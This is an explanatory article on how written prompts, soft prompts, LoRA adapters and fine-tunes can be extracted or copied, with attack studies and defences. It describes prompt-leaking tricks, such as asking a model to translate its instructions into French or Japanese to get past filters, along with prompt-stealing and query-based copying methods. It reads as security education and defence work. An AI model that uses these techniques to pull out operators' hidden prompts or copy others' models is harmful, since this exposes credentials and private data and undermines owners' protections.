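# Deploying adapted language models when their prompts, adapters and fine-tunes can be extracted

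## What an adaptation is and what can be taken from it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score, or logit, for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Training one from scratch is expensive, so most organisations start from a base model, a general model that someone else has trained, often with weights that anyone may download. They adapt it to a particular job by writing instructions, training a small set of extra numbers, or training the whole network further on their own examples.

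The adaptation produced by that work is usually small compared with the base model, but it contains nearly everything the organisation itself contributed. Its owner then has to give others some form of access to it. Users send it queries, a cloud company runs it, a partner helps to train it, or strangers download the file. Any of these parties may be able to obtain something the owner never meant to release, which is generally called extraction. Training data is one example. In a December 2024 keynote, Franziska Boenisch called its privacy crucial to the trustworthy deployment of language models and pointed to how easily sensitive data can leak from adaptations.

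### Four ways to adapt a model

A hypothetical clinic wants software to sort each message that patients send through its online portal into one of five classes: appointments, prescriptions, test results, billing and urgent symptoms. It has years of messages that its nurses sorted by hand. It downloads an open model with 8 billion weights.

The cheapest way to adapt the model is to write a prompt. A member of staff describes the five classes in plain language, perhaps with a few sample messages, and the software puts this text in front of every patient message. This gives the model more text to condition on without changing its weights. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) likens such a prompt to the core program logic of ordinary software, with the language model as the engine that executes it. Owners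 value the prompt as intellectual property for that reason, and it also contains whatever else its writer included, such as escalation rules or a duty doctor's phone number.

A written prompt can hold only as many examples as fit in the model's input. Training doesn't have this limit, and it used to perform much better. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) cites a score of 71.8 on the SuperGLUE language tests for GPT-3 with a prompt and a few examples, against 89.3 for a fine-tuned model one-sixteenth its size. Current models follow instructions far better than GPT-3 did, but a clinic with years of sorted messages still has a reason to train a model on them.

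Lester and colleagues proposed the soft prompt. A language model first turns each token into a vector, which in the clinic's model is a row of 4,096 numbers. The rows for a written prompt come from a fixed table with one row per token, whereas training adjusts the rows of a soft prompt directly. If the message becomes a matrix X with n rows, the soft prompt is a matrix P with p rows of the same width, and the model processes the two stacked together, [P; X], as p + n rows. Training updates only P, not the model's weights. On an 11-billion-weight model, Lester and colleagues matched the quality of full fine-tuning with over 20,000 times fewer task-specific numbers.

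They could not read the trained vectors as text, except that when training started from the vectors of the class names, the words nearest to the finished vectors were typically still those names. A thief who obtained the clinic's soft prompt could quite possibly identify the five classes from these nearest words, but little else.

An adapter goes inside the network. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, which turns an input x into W₀x. LoRA freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The layer then computes

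h = W₀x + BAx.

The number r is the rank, and it is much smaller than d or k. The matrix A squeezes the input down to r numbers and B spreads those r numbers back over the full output, so at rank 16 everything the adapter contributes to that layer passes through sixteen numbers. Training starts with B at zero, which means that the adapted model begins as an exact replica of the base. (In practice a fixed scale factor multiplies BA, and one can fold it into B.)

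The owner may keep BA separate at serving time or merge it permanently into W₀. Merging does not slow the model down. Older adapter designs insert extra layers that each input must pass through, and in Hu and colleagues' timings these slowed a small model, GPT-2 medium, by 21 to 30 per cent on single short inputs. Keeping BA separate lets one copy of the base model serve many customers with different adapters. Merging does not hide BA if the base model is public, because anyone who obtains the merged weights can subtract W₀ to recover it, apart from rounding error.

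A fine-tune changes all or most of the base weights. The change has as many numbers as the model itself, so it is awkward to store. Hu and colleagues estimated that each fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 takes 350 GB, while a rank-4 LoRA adapter for the same model takes 35 MB. Many authors use "fine-tuning" more broadly. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses it to include adapters and a relative of the soft prompt.

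### How big the clinic's adaptation is

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures an adaptation by the fewest bytes needed to rebuild the trained model from the public base. This is also the right measure for theft, since a thief can download the base too. The method in the paper's title is an extreme case because its file stores no trained numbers, only a compressed list of which base weights to set to zero. For each matrix it adapts, LoRA stores r times the sum of the matrix's input and output widths in trained numbers, where r is the adapter's rank.

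The clinic's model has the dimensions that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists for Llama 3 8B: 32 layers, a hidden width of 4,096, 32 attention heads and 8 key-value heads. Each head is 128 numbers wide, as the configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) confirms for the 3.1 version, so keys and values have a width of 8 × 128 = 1,024. The clinic puts rank-16 adapters on two matrices in every layer, the query projection and the value projection:

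- query: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers
- value: 16 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 81,920 numbers
- all 32 layers: 32 × 212,992 = 6,815,744 numbers

| Form | Trained numbers | Size at 16 bits per number |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt, about a page | none | a few kilobytes of text |
| Soft prompt, 50 vectors | 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 | about 0.4 MB |
| LoRA adapter, rank 16, query and value | about 6.8 million | about 14 MB |
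| Fine-tune | about 8 billion | about 16 GB |

Real adapter files are similar in size. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM* (2025) reports a 33.6 MB chemistry adapter for an 8-billion-weight model. The clinic's adapter would take 27 MB if it stored each number at 32 bits, which is small enough for an employee to send as an email attachment.

A 14 MB file can also hold a fair amount of text. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) starts from the premise that an adapter's capacity limits what sharing it can expose. In its tests, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per weight. At that rate, the clinic's adapter, with its 6.8 million numbers, could hold about 3.4 MB, or more than six thousand messages of 500 characters. This is a rough upper limit, since the rate comes from full fine-tuning, and training on a sorting task may not reach it.

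### Why a thief does not need the exact numbers

Suppose an outsider tries to work out the clinic's B and A from the way the adapted model behaves. There is no unique answer to find. Take any invertible matrix R with r rows and r columns, replace B by BR, and replace A by R⁻¹A. Then

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = B(RR⁻¹)A = BA.

Both pairs of matrices have the same product, so every layer computes exactly what it did before, and no one can distinguish the pairs by querying the model. In a rank-1 example, the column (2, 4) times the row (3, 1) gives a matrix with rows (6, 2) and (12, 4), and so does the column (1, 2) times the row (6, 2). Researchers who train networks to analyse adapter files constantly encounter this ambiguity, and *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) and *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) both design their methods to account for it.

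This ambiguity does not protect the owner, because a thief who has any pair with the right product has the adapter. At rank 16, the choice of R accounts for 256 degrees of freedom in a query pair of 131,072 numbers, and the other 130,816 determine the product. An owner can also recognise a stolen copy even if the thief has remixed its factors. Han and colleagues reduce every pair to a standard form. They split B and the transpose of A into perpendicular directions and small square remainders (a QR decomposition), multiply the two remainders, and take the singular value decomposition of the result. Pairs with the same product have the same singular values and directions, up to sign conventions and ties. If the thief trains the adapter further, the product changes and the match is no longer exact.

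Different weights can also produce the same outputs in a whole network. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out that, in a common type of network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, as does reordering the neurons. Exact recovery from inputs and outputs is therefore impossible in principle, so they define weaker goals that an attacker can pursue. Functionally equivalent extraction produces a network that gives the same output as the original on every possible input. Fidelity extraction tries to maximize agreement, the share of inputs from some stated source on which the copy and the original give the same answer. Task accuracy extraction tries only to make the copy right as often as possible.

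Work on recovering weights directly still aims at equivalence. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the outputs of the copy and the original differ by at most ε on all but a fraction ξ of inputs, and it sets ξ to zero. Equivalence can be very hard to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that respond only on a tiny part of the input space, which an attacker needs a number of queries exponential in the network's width to find. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites their paper as showing that extracting functionally equivalent models is NP-hard, or computationally prohibitive. Their theorem is narrower. It shows that checking whether two networks are equivalent, given the weights of both, is NP-hard.

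None of this should reassure the clinic, because worst-case results cover all possible inputs. A competitor who wants the clinic's sorter needs only a copy that agrees with it on a high proportion of the messages patients actually send.

### What an attacker can take

The most obvious loss is the adaptation itself: the text of the prompt, the vectors of the soft prompt, the product BA, or the fine-tuned weights. Anyone who has it can run it on their own copy of the base model for as long as they like, without the owner's knowledge.

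A functional copy is a different model that behaves like the original. It need not share any of the original's weights or have the same architecture. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The attacker writes a set of queries, records the target's answer to each, and trains their own model to give similar answers. Training on another model's outputs is called distillation, an ordinary technique that many firms use on their own models.

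A copy can be as accurate as the original and still disagree with it on some inputs. Say the clinic's sorter gets 90 messages in 100 right, and a copy also gets 90 right but makes its mistakes on ten different messages. The two are equally accurate but agree on only 80 messages. That copy is accurate enough for a rival who wants to sell a sorting service. Someone who wants to find out which wording pushes a message into the urgent class needs a copy that agrees with the original, including on its mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues call the first motive theft and the second reconnaissance.

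An attacker may also want to know the structure or lineage of an adaptation: which base model it came from, which layers it changes, at what rank, and whether it descends from someone else's work. The shapes of the matrices in a LoRA file reveal the rank and the layers. Han and colleagues predicted how well adapters would score on a set of science questions from their weights, without running the model. Their predictions were off by about a third of a percentage point on average. They had first trained their predictor on many adapters of the same kind with known scores, and an attacker would have to build a similar collection. Inferring the subject matter of the training data was much harder for language adapters. On adapters trained on text with different emotions, the method scored 61 for area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

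The remaining target is the training data, and NIST sorts attacks on it by what the attacker learns. Membership inference reveals whether a given record was in the training set, data reconstruction and extraction recover its content, and property inference reveals something about the set as a whole, such as the share of records with a sensitive trait. Membership alone can be sensitive, depending on where the records came from. In NIST's example, a study of patients with a rare disease, being in the data reveals a person's diagnosis, and in the clinic's case it reveals that the person was a patient.

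Zhao and colleagues divide the field differently, into attacks on functionality, training data and prompts, and they include recovery of weights and architecture under functionality. Their scheme follows the research literature. Separating object, copy, structure and data is more useful to an owner, because one can leak without the others. For example, a rival can build a good copy of the sorter without seeing any patient's message.

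### Where the attacker stands

What someone can take depends heavily on what access they have. A neighbouring practice might pay to send its own messages through the clinic's sorter, while a cloud company runs the model. A second clinic might train the model jointly with the first, with each keeping its messages on its own systems and exchanging only weight updates. If the clinic publishes the adapter, anyone can download it.

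| Position | What the attacker sees | What the attacker must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| User of the interface (neighbouring practice) | Own queries and the answers: a class name, or also the logits if the clinic returns them | The written prompt, the trained numbers, the training messages |
| Host (cloud company) | The adaptation in full, plus every query and answer, unless the clinic shields them | The training messages, if training took place elsewhere |
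| Partner in training (second clinic) | Its own messages, the shared model as it develops, and the updates that the training method passes on | The other clinic's messages |
| Recipient of the file (downloader) | All the trained numbers, the rank and the adapted layers; can run unlimited private queries | The training messages, and any written prompt that the file leaves out |

Most research on prompts and copying assumes the attacker has the same access as a user. Yang and colleagues, for instance, assume an attacker who can send unlimited queries and read the answers but knows nothing about the model's internals. Security researchers call this a black-box attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, and NIST calls the cases in between "gray-box".

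Users with only black-box access to an adapted open model can often still get most of its weights. If the neighbouring practice learns or guesses which base model the clinic chose, it can download all 8 billion base weights. It then lacks only the adapter, which has less than a tenth of one per cent as many weights. Results for attackers who start without any weights may therefore understate what the clinic's users can do.

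Li and colleagues also list four kinds of access (to training data, to weights, to the channels through which people share adapters, and to commercial fine-tuning services), but their attacker wants to plant something harmful in a model, so the recipient of a file can be the victim. They describe the open sharing of LoRA adapters as commonplace.

### What the clinic wants to keep, and from whom

The clinic's old messages are the first thing to protect. Nobody outside the clinic should be able to recover a sentence from them or learn that a particular person wrote one. This applies to the practice, the cloud company, any downloader and the partner clinic. Joint training doesn't give the partner clinic a right to read the messages.

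The nurses' sorting is worth money, so the clinic would rather paying users did not copy the sorter and resell it. This is a commercial concern, since a copy does not harm patients if it contains none of their words. The clinic also wants to keep its written rules for urgent messages from patients, because someone who knows them can phrase a routine request so that it jumps the queue. The clinic can tell anyone which base model it uses and the rank of the adapter.

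Because these wishes differ so much, the clinic learns very little from a general assurance that the system is secure. A deployment is trustworthy to the extent that its owner can name an asset, an attacker and a limit up to which somebody has tested the protection. "Our model keeps data private" includes none of these. A more useful claim would be that a neighbouring practice that sees only class names, and may send 10,000 messages, can tell training messages from other messages at most slightly better than chance, even with the strongest attack the testers could mount. Another tester can try to disprove that claim, and the clinic can see that it doesn't cover the cloud company.

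Such a claim also needs a date, because NIST notes that many defences against attacks on machine learning seem to work but have not been proved to, and that new attacks may defeat them. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one training record can change what the owner releases, is a partial exception. But it covers only the training data, and NIST states that it does not guarantee protection against model extraction. A clinic that uses it can quantify the protection of its patients' messages but still has no assurance that a competitor cannot copy the sorter.

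## Whether a written prompt can be kept secret

Developers call a standing prompt like the clinic's a system prompt, and the model reads it and each patient's message as one stream of text. An outsider can extract the prompt by sending messages that get the model to repeat it, which is called prompt extraction or, often, prompt leaking. An outsider can also infer the prompt by collecting ordinary inputs and outputs and writing a new prompt that would produce similar outputs, which is called prompt stealing. *PRSA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that stealing works even when the attacker can't send messages to the model. For example, online marketplaces that sell prompts advertise each one with a sample of its output.

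### Getting a model to repeat its prompt

By 2023 people had posted what they said were the hidden prompts of Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat, but outsiders could not check them. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, therefore attacked prompts they already knew. They gave 853 test prompts to 11 models and sent up to 105 differently worded requests for each. They counted a prompt as approximately extracted if at least 90 per cent of its tokens appeared, in order, in the attacker's best guess. The average success rate ranged from 68 per cent on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to 95 per cent on the largest Llama 2 chat model. On GPT-4 it was 86 per cent, and the attack cost under a dollar per prompt.

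A real attacker also has to tell a genuine prompt from one the model made up. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to judge this from how well the answers to different requests agreed. Guesses it was confident in were right more than 90 per cent of the time for most of the models they plotted.

Those models are long out of date. Developers have since trained models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested how well models follow that ranking. On 6 October 2026 they fixed a list of 363 models offered through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models. They gave each model a random 16-character code and a strict order never to reveal it. An AI agent, directed by a researcher, then tried to extract the code. A model counted as captured only if the exact code appeared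 in a reply.

The agent captured the prompts of 296 of the 363 models. Another 17 could not be tested through text, so its success rate among the rest was 86 per cent. Most captures took a single message. Asking the model to translate its instructions into French worked on 116 models, and asking it to put them into simpler English worked on another 67. The 296 include DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model that ran the agent.

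Fifty models never revealed the code, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Late in the campaign, the agent held 544 conversations built on language tasks, 601 on code and configuration formats and 556 that asked for visible reasoning, and none of them extracted the code. Slightly older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 revealed it. The choice of base model therefore seems to matter much more than it did in 2023, when GPT-4 did no better than much smaller models.

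It is unclear how far the fifty can be trusted. Serpa and colleagues say that a failed attack shows only that the techniques they tried did not work. They did not repeat attempts for each model and technique. A model may also treat a meaningless code differently from something labelled as a password or a patient's record.

Deployed applications protect their prompts no better than the bare models do. In the 2026 study that likened a prompt to program logic, Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested 200 applications from each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. They sent each application attack queries that security enthusiasts had already published, using each query ten times. When they could reach the developer, they asked whether the output was the real prompt. Otherwise, they counted a prompt as extracted only if at least seven of the ten replies had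 the same content and two researchers agreed.

By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (89 per cent) leaked, and the rate ranged from 81 to 93.5 per cent across platforms. The standard is less strict than the 2023 experiment's, because a model can make up the same text seven times and a leak need not include the whole prompt. But the overall rate is close to the 92.2 per cent that Serpa and colleagues cite from a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and others of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT.

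Every leaked prompt revealed how its application worked. About 5 per cent also exposed private documents, 2.9 per cent gave developers' personal details, in some cases a home address, and 1.6 per cent (about 17 applications) contained credentials such as API keys, the passwords that one program uses to call another. The developer of a popular travel planner had pasted the key to a mapping service into the prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service on the developer's account.

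### Inferring a prompt from what it produces

PRSA, the prompt-stealing attack that gives the 2025 paper its title, needs only one example of an input and its output, plus the category of the prompt, such as email or travel. It first uses a language model to guess the prompt. It improves the guess by using about 50 public prompts from the same category to identify which features, such as tone or structure, guesses tend to get wrong. It then removes words that come from the sample input. Without this step, a prompt inferred from a smartphone advertisement would still mention smartphones when someone used it for laptops.

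Yang, Li and colleagues bought 360 prompts from the marketplace PromptBase and tried to reproduce each from its public sample. They compared the stolen prompt's outputs with the original's for meaning, grammar and structure, and counted an attack as successful only if it passed a threshold on each. Their attack, PRSA, succeeded on 46.1 per cent of prompts written for GPT-4, against 17.8 per cent for the best earlier method. The figures for GPT-3.5 prompts were 31.7 and 8.3 per cent. They also attacked 100 popular GPT Store applications whose developers claimed to have protected the prompt, and succeeded on 52 per cent, against 39 per cent for the best competing method. A successful theft cost at most about an eighth of the prompt's price. The test was fairly light because they compared outputs on only two new inputs per prompt.

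A study from the CISPA research centre in Germany reached a very different conclusion. In *On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks on In-The-Wild Prompts*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested PRSA and two other attacks on 421 prompts that ordinary users had shared on Reddit, Discord and similar sites, and concluded that all three performed poorly. They measured similarity with METEOR, which scores from 0 to 1 how many words two texts share, allowing for synonyms. PRSA's best scores were 0.207 for the prompts and 0.323 for the outputs.

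Much of the gap arises because the two teams measured different things. METEOR mainly measures how closely the recovered wording matches the original, while PRSA's success rate doesn't depend on wording. In one of the CISPA examples, the original is a long brief for a satirical stand-up routine about Vladimir Putin, with instructions on audience, references and recent news. The recovered version is one sentence asking for a comedy routine about Putin and Russian politics. It scores 0.052 on METEOR and 0.892 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. But even crude attacks can score high for meaning. PRSA's outputs averaged 0.871, and the crudest attack, which asks a model to guess the prompt, averaged 0.872.

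The prompts differed too. Marketplace prompts are templates that come with a known category and a sample input. Tan and colleagues excluded templates and gave the attacker only an output. They had to create categories with topic-sorting software, which placed 259 of the prompts in six groups and left 162 ungrouped. Even within a group, the prompts had few common features for PRSA to learn. They also used GPT-3.5, on which PRSA performs worse, according to its own paper. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

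Tan and colleagues then built a stronger attack. In each of six rounds, it compares outputs, writes a criticism of the current guess and revises the guess. With GPT-4 Turbo as the guesser, the METEOR score for outputs rose to 0.586, but the score for prompts reached only 0.260. The attacker cannot tell which details of an output the prompt asked for and which the model supplied. An outsider with only the outputs is therefore more likely to get a prompt that does roughly the same job than to recover the owner's text, though a rough equivalent may be enough for a competitor.

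### Instructions, filters and unreadable prompts

The commonest defence is a sentence in the prompt that tells the model not to reveal it. In 2025 Yang, Li and colleagues still wrote that such instructions easily mitigate extraction. The later survey of 1,200 applications makes that hard to believe, because about 52 per cent of the applications that leaked contained one. (To work out how much the instructions help, one would also need the share among the 136 applications that did not leak.)

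Yang, Zeng and colleagues examined three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to find the reason. To produce each token, a model scores all the earlier tokens for relevance and converts the scores into attention weights with an exponential formula, which turns small differences in score into large differences in weight. In successful attacks, most of the attention weight for the first token of the answer was already on the attacker's request, and very little was on the defensive instruction. This is a correlation, but it suggests why stronger wording alone may not help much.

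The same team compared defences on these models, using 50 realistic prompts, 200 attack queries per model and about 5,000 ordinary queries. An AI judge scored how much of the prompt came out and how useful the ordinary answers remained. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, the size of model the clinic uses:

| Defence | How it works | Leakage, 1–10 (lower is better) | Usefulness, 1–10 (higher is better) |
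|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | Tells the model not to reveal the prompt | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| PromptKeeper | Checks each answer for signs of a leak | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation | Replaces the text with a soft prompt | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | Replaces the text with vectors added inside the network | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | Keeps the text and the instruction, and adds a soft prompt after them | 1.40 | 7.13 |

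Output filters have to detect leaks in any form. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues got round English-language filters by asking commercial chatbots to give their prompts in languages such as Japanese, then translating the answers back. PromptKeeper detects leaks statistically instead of by matching words, and it cut leakage to about 2.5 on the two other models. But it flagged many harmless answers as leaks, because answers to open-ended questions vary more than its design allows for. Filters work better when looking for one fixed string. A check for the literal code would have blocked every reply that Serpa and colleagues counted as a capture, although an attacker who knew about the check would ask for the code in an altered form.

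PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the written prompt with trained vectors, so the model has no text to repeat. The owner trains the vectors until the model answers roughly as it did with the prompt. This nearly eliminated leakage, but the training examples cannot cover everything a complicated prompt does, and the answers got noticeably worse. An agent whose prompt contained many detailed rules lost much of its intended behaviour under PromptObfuscation.

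Yang, Zeng and colleagues' own method, AREA, trains a soft prompt to direct attention back to the defensive instruction. Training took about nine minutes per prompt on one high-end processor. AREA resisted queries written with knowledge of the defence, with scores of 1.00 to 1.34. It was weaker against an attacker who could refine queries for 90 rounds and keep those that came closest to the true prompt, though that attacker recovered mostly paraphrase. This result is an upper bound, because a real attacker could not make comparisons with the true prompt. All these soft-prompt methods need access to the model's internals. The clinic has that because it runs an open model, but a customer of a closed commercial service usually does not.

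A prompt's behaviour can still be copied when the prompt itself is unreadable. If the vectors work as intended, the answers stay much the same, and PRSA uses only the answers. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest that soft prompts might make a prompt's purpose harder to infer, but they report no test of this, and the extraction tests above do not address it. They did test two other protections against PRSA. Scrambling half of the sample output cut the similarity in meaning and grammar by more than 20 per cent, but the text became hard to read once more than 30 per cent was scrambled. A watermark in the original prompt left no detectable trace in the outputs of the stolen prompts. A rival can also train a functional copy directly on the answers, without recovering the prompt.

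### What to leave out of a prompt

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gives system prompt leakage its own entry in its 2025 list for language-model applications. In the entry, as Serpa and colleagues quote it, OWASP tells developers not to treat a system prompt as secret or rely on it for security. Developers must also not store items such as API keys, database credentials and connection strings in it.

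The working rule is to put no credentials or personal records in a prompt, and to write the rest on the assumption that users will be able to read it. Every defence above either leaks under some attack or makes the application worse, and a leaked key does damage even if its owner may have a legal claim afterwards. Leaving a key out is easy, because the software around the model can hold it and make any calls that need it. The clinic's duty doctor's phone number likewise belongs in the portal's code, which can display it whenever the sorter returns the urgent class.

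The rules for urgent messages are harder to keep secret because the model needs them to classify messages. The clinic can have the portal discard any answer other than the five class names, so the model cannot repeat its prompt to a patient. Someone who sends many variants of a message could still learn which phrasings count as urgent. Serpa and colleagues advise developers to enforce critical behaviour outside the model, which here could mean having a nurse check each urgent message before it moves up the queue. A patient who had worked out the rules would then gain very little from them.

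## Copying a soft prompt, adapter or fine-tune by querying it

If a neighbouring practice pays to use the clinic's sorter, normal use gives it a long list of patient messages, each with the class the sorter assigned. The practice can train a functional copy on this list and stop paying.

The practice doesn't need to know what kind of adaptation the clinic made, because it can train an adapter to imitate the answers of a soft prompt, a fine-tune or another adapter. (A partner in joint training also sees weight updates, which make other attacks possible.)

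### What the copier has to learn

The sorter's answer to a message x depends on the public base weights W and the clinic's private adaptation θ*. Since the practice can download W, it only has to find some θ that sorts messages the same way as θ*. The base model can already process English and distinguish a drug name from a date, but the practice still has to learn how the clinic assigns messages to its five classes.

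To do this, it sends n messages x₁ to xₙ, records the answers y₁ to yₙ, and looks for the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; W, θ)).

Here f(xᵢ; W, θ) is the copy's answer, and the loss L measures how far that answer is from the clinic's. When the clinic returns only a class name, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the copy gives that class. Suppose the clinic calls a message urgent. A copy that gives "urgent" a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36, and a copy that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. If the clinic returns a probability for every class, the practice can train the copy to match all five probabilities. The copy learns more from each message this way, because a class name alone doesn't show whether the sorter gave that class a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

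Researchers usually report a copy's accuracy or its agreement with the original, along with the number of queries used. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how well the copier could have done without querying. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) used extra controls to distinguish what attackers gained by querying from what they already had. Prior knowledge was the main factor in both the performance and the cost of the attacks. For example, a rival with its own nurses and patient messages could build a decent sorter without querying the clinic's.

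### Copying text classifiers from labels alone

*Last One Standing* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared how easily an outsider could copy three kinds of adaptation: soft prompts, LoRA adapters, and written prompts with four worked examples. The researchers adapted GPT-2 (124 million weights), GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) and LLaMA-7B to four classification tasks, and tuned the adaptations to be about equally accurate. The attacker knew the base model but used only the label returned for each query. It trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on these labels, regardless of which kind of adaptation it was copying. The researchers ran each attack five times and measured how often the copy agreed with the original.

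One task, DBPedia, is to sort short encyclopedia descriptions into 14 classes such as company, athlete and village. On this task, 1,000 queries were enough for more than 80 per cent agreement on all three base models. All three kinds of adaptation could be copied.

The attacker did not need real examples either. In a second version of the attack, Wen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a one-line description of the task and asked for 20 suitable sentences, repeating the request a hundred times to get 2,000 queries. In most cases these worked nearly as well as real text from the same source as the owner's data. On GPT-2-XL, they worked better than the real text for two of the four tasks, sorting news and sorting questions. A shortage of patient messages would therefore not be much of an obstacle for the neighbouring practice.

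The clinic's sorter may well be harder to copy than these classifiers. Wen and colleagues trained the DBPedia adapters on only 300 labelled examples and the soft prompts on 800, so a copier with 1,000 answers had more labelled examples than the owner. The clinic's nurses sorted messages for years, and some of the distinctions they made may show up only in rare messages. The experiment also didn't include a copy trained without queries, so we can't tell how much of the 80 per cent came from the service.

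Direct tests on soft prompts seem to be rare. This experiment used prompts ten vectors long and models that are now several generations old. More recent support is indirect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a model following a system prompt behaves much like one with a fixed vector added to its internal computation, and that a second model trained on the first model's outputs acquired a similar vector. If this holds more widely, a copier can train the effect of a prompt into a model's weights without seeing the prompt.

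### Using the same base model or a different one

The best-known attack on adapters, *StolenLoRA*, targets image classifiers. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) took a vision model with public weights and trained rank-4 LoRA adapters for five tasks, such as distinguishing bird species or kinds of room. Their attacker knows the class names but has no images from the owner's data.

The attacker first has GPT-4o mini write many varied descriptions of each class, specifying the subject, background, angle, lighting and style. An image generator then turns each description into a picture. In the simple version of the attack, the attacker sends these pictures to the service and trains a copy on its answers.

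The more elaborate version saves queries for the pictures that are hardest to label. The attacker first trains a rough copy without querying the service, using the class name each picture was generated from as its label. It then generates new pictures and compares the copy's prediction for each with the intended class. If they match and the copy is at least 95 per cent confident, the attacker keeps the intended class as the label. Of the remaining pictures, it sends the service the ones the copy is least sure about. It then retrains the copy on all the pictures labelled so far and repeats until it has used its 10,000 queries.

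Wang and colleagues define success as the copy's accuracy divided by the original's. The table compares the elaborate version of their method with Knockoff Nets, an older method whose queries in this comparison came from three million captioned web images.

| Task | Accuracy of the original, % | Knockoff Nets, same base | StolenLoRA, same base | Knockoff Nets, different base | StolenLoRA, different base |
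|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.09 | 80.54 | 83.13 | 7.69 | 56.92 |
| Objects | 94.47 | 90.71 | 94.53 | 43.76 | 68.82 |
| Indoor scenes | 85.52 | 92.59 | 96.60 | 48.87 | 76.09 |
| Food | 91.07 | 90.62 | 88.47 | 15.89 | 48.90 |
| Flowers | 98.66 | 77.28 | 88.65 | 14.35 | 61.99 |

The headline figure, 96.60 per cent, is for indoor scenes with the same base model. The paper's abstract mentions it together with attacks from a different base, but the best of those reached 76.09 per cent. The figure is the copy's accuracy on the test images (82.61 per cent) divided by the original's (85.52 per cent), so it doesn't measure how often the two agree. They could agree on anything from 68 to 97 per cent of the images, depending on how far their mistakes overlap.

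The base model mattered more than the method. With the same base, the older attack did nearly as well as the new one on three tasks and better on food. With a different base, it did far worse. Part of this drop may be because the different base was trained on fewer images and without labels, which may have made it a weaker starting point for these tasks. An attacker with a different but equally good base might do better than the table suggests.

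Returning only class names gave the owner limited protection. On the bird task, with the same base model, the simple attack's accuracy fell from 75.35 to 67.00 per cent without the probabilities. Some copies built on a different base model improved.

Wang and colleagues also trained a copy from the different base on the owner's training images, to see what a nearly perfect theft would produce. The copy stayed close to the original on the kind of images the owner had trained for, but diverged more on unrelated ones. A copy like this would suit a reseller better than someone who wants to probe the original for weaknesses.

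Their proposed defence is to train two adapters, A and B, and answer each query with one of them at random. The training objective is

L(A) + L(B) − λ KL(A‖B),

where the first two terms are the adapters' errors on the task, KL measures how much their predicted probabilities differ, and λ sets how much weight that difference gets. Both adapters should be accurate, but a copier who trains on a mixture of their answers gets inconsistent lessons. On the bird task with the same base, the defence cut the accuracy of the Knockoff Nets copy from about 71 to 21 per cent. The elaborate StolenLoRA attack lost only 9.63 points and still reached about 64 per cent. With a different base it lost 14.34 points.

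Wang and colleagues call the defence preliminary, and it stopped only the weaker attack. It would also cause a problem for the clinic, because the model could label the same message urgent one day and routine the next.

Research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait or skill from another model's answers that have nothing to do with it, also provides evidence on the base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a current open model, until it counted letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy. It then trained a fresh copy of the same base on 11,000 of the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated instructions. This student got better at counting letters but remained far behind its teacher. A student built on a different base, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for a control that learned from the unadapted model.

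A shared base may not be necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, training text, size and architecture of the two models, and concluded that subliminal learning does not require them to share any of these. Its experiments used models that had only general training on text, whereas most deployed models have also been trained for conversation. An owner should therefore assume that keeping the base model secret will slow a copier down but may not stop one.

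### What the queries cost

If each of 10,000 queries takes 300 tokens, counting both the message and the answer, the copier pays for 3 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of 10 dollars per million tokens, that comes to 30 dollars, so price will rarely stop anyone who wants a copy.

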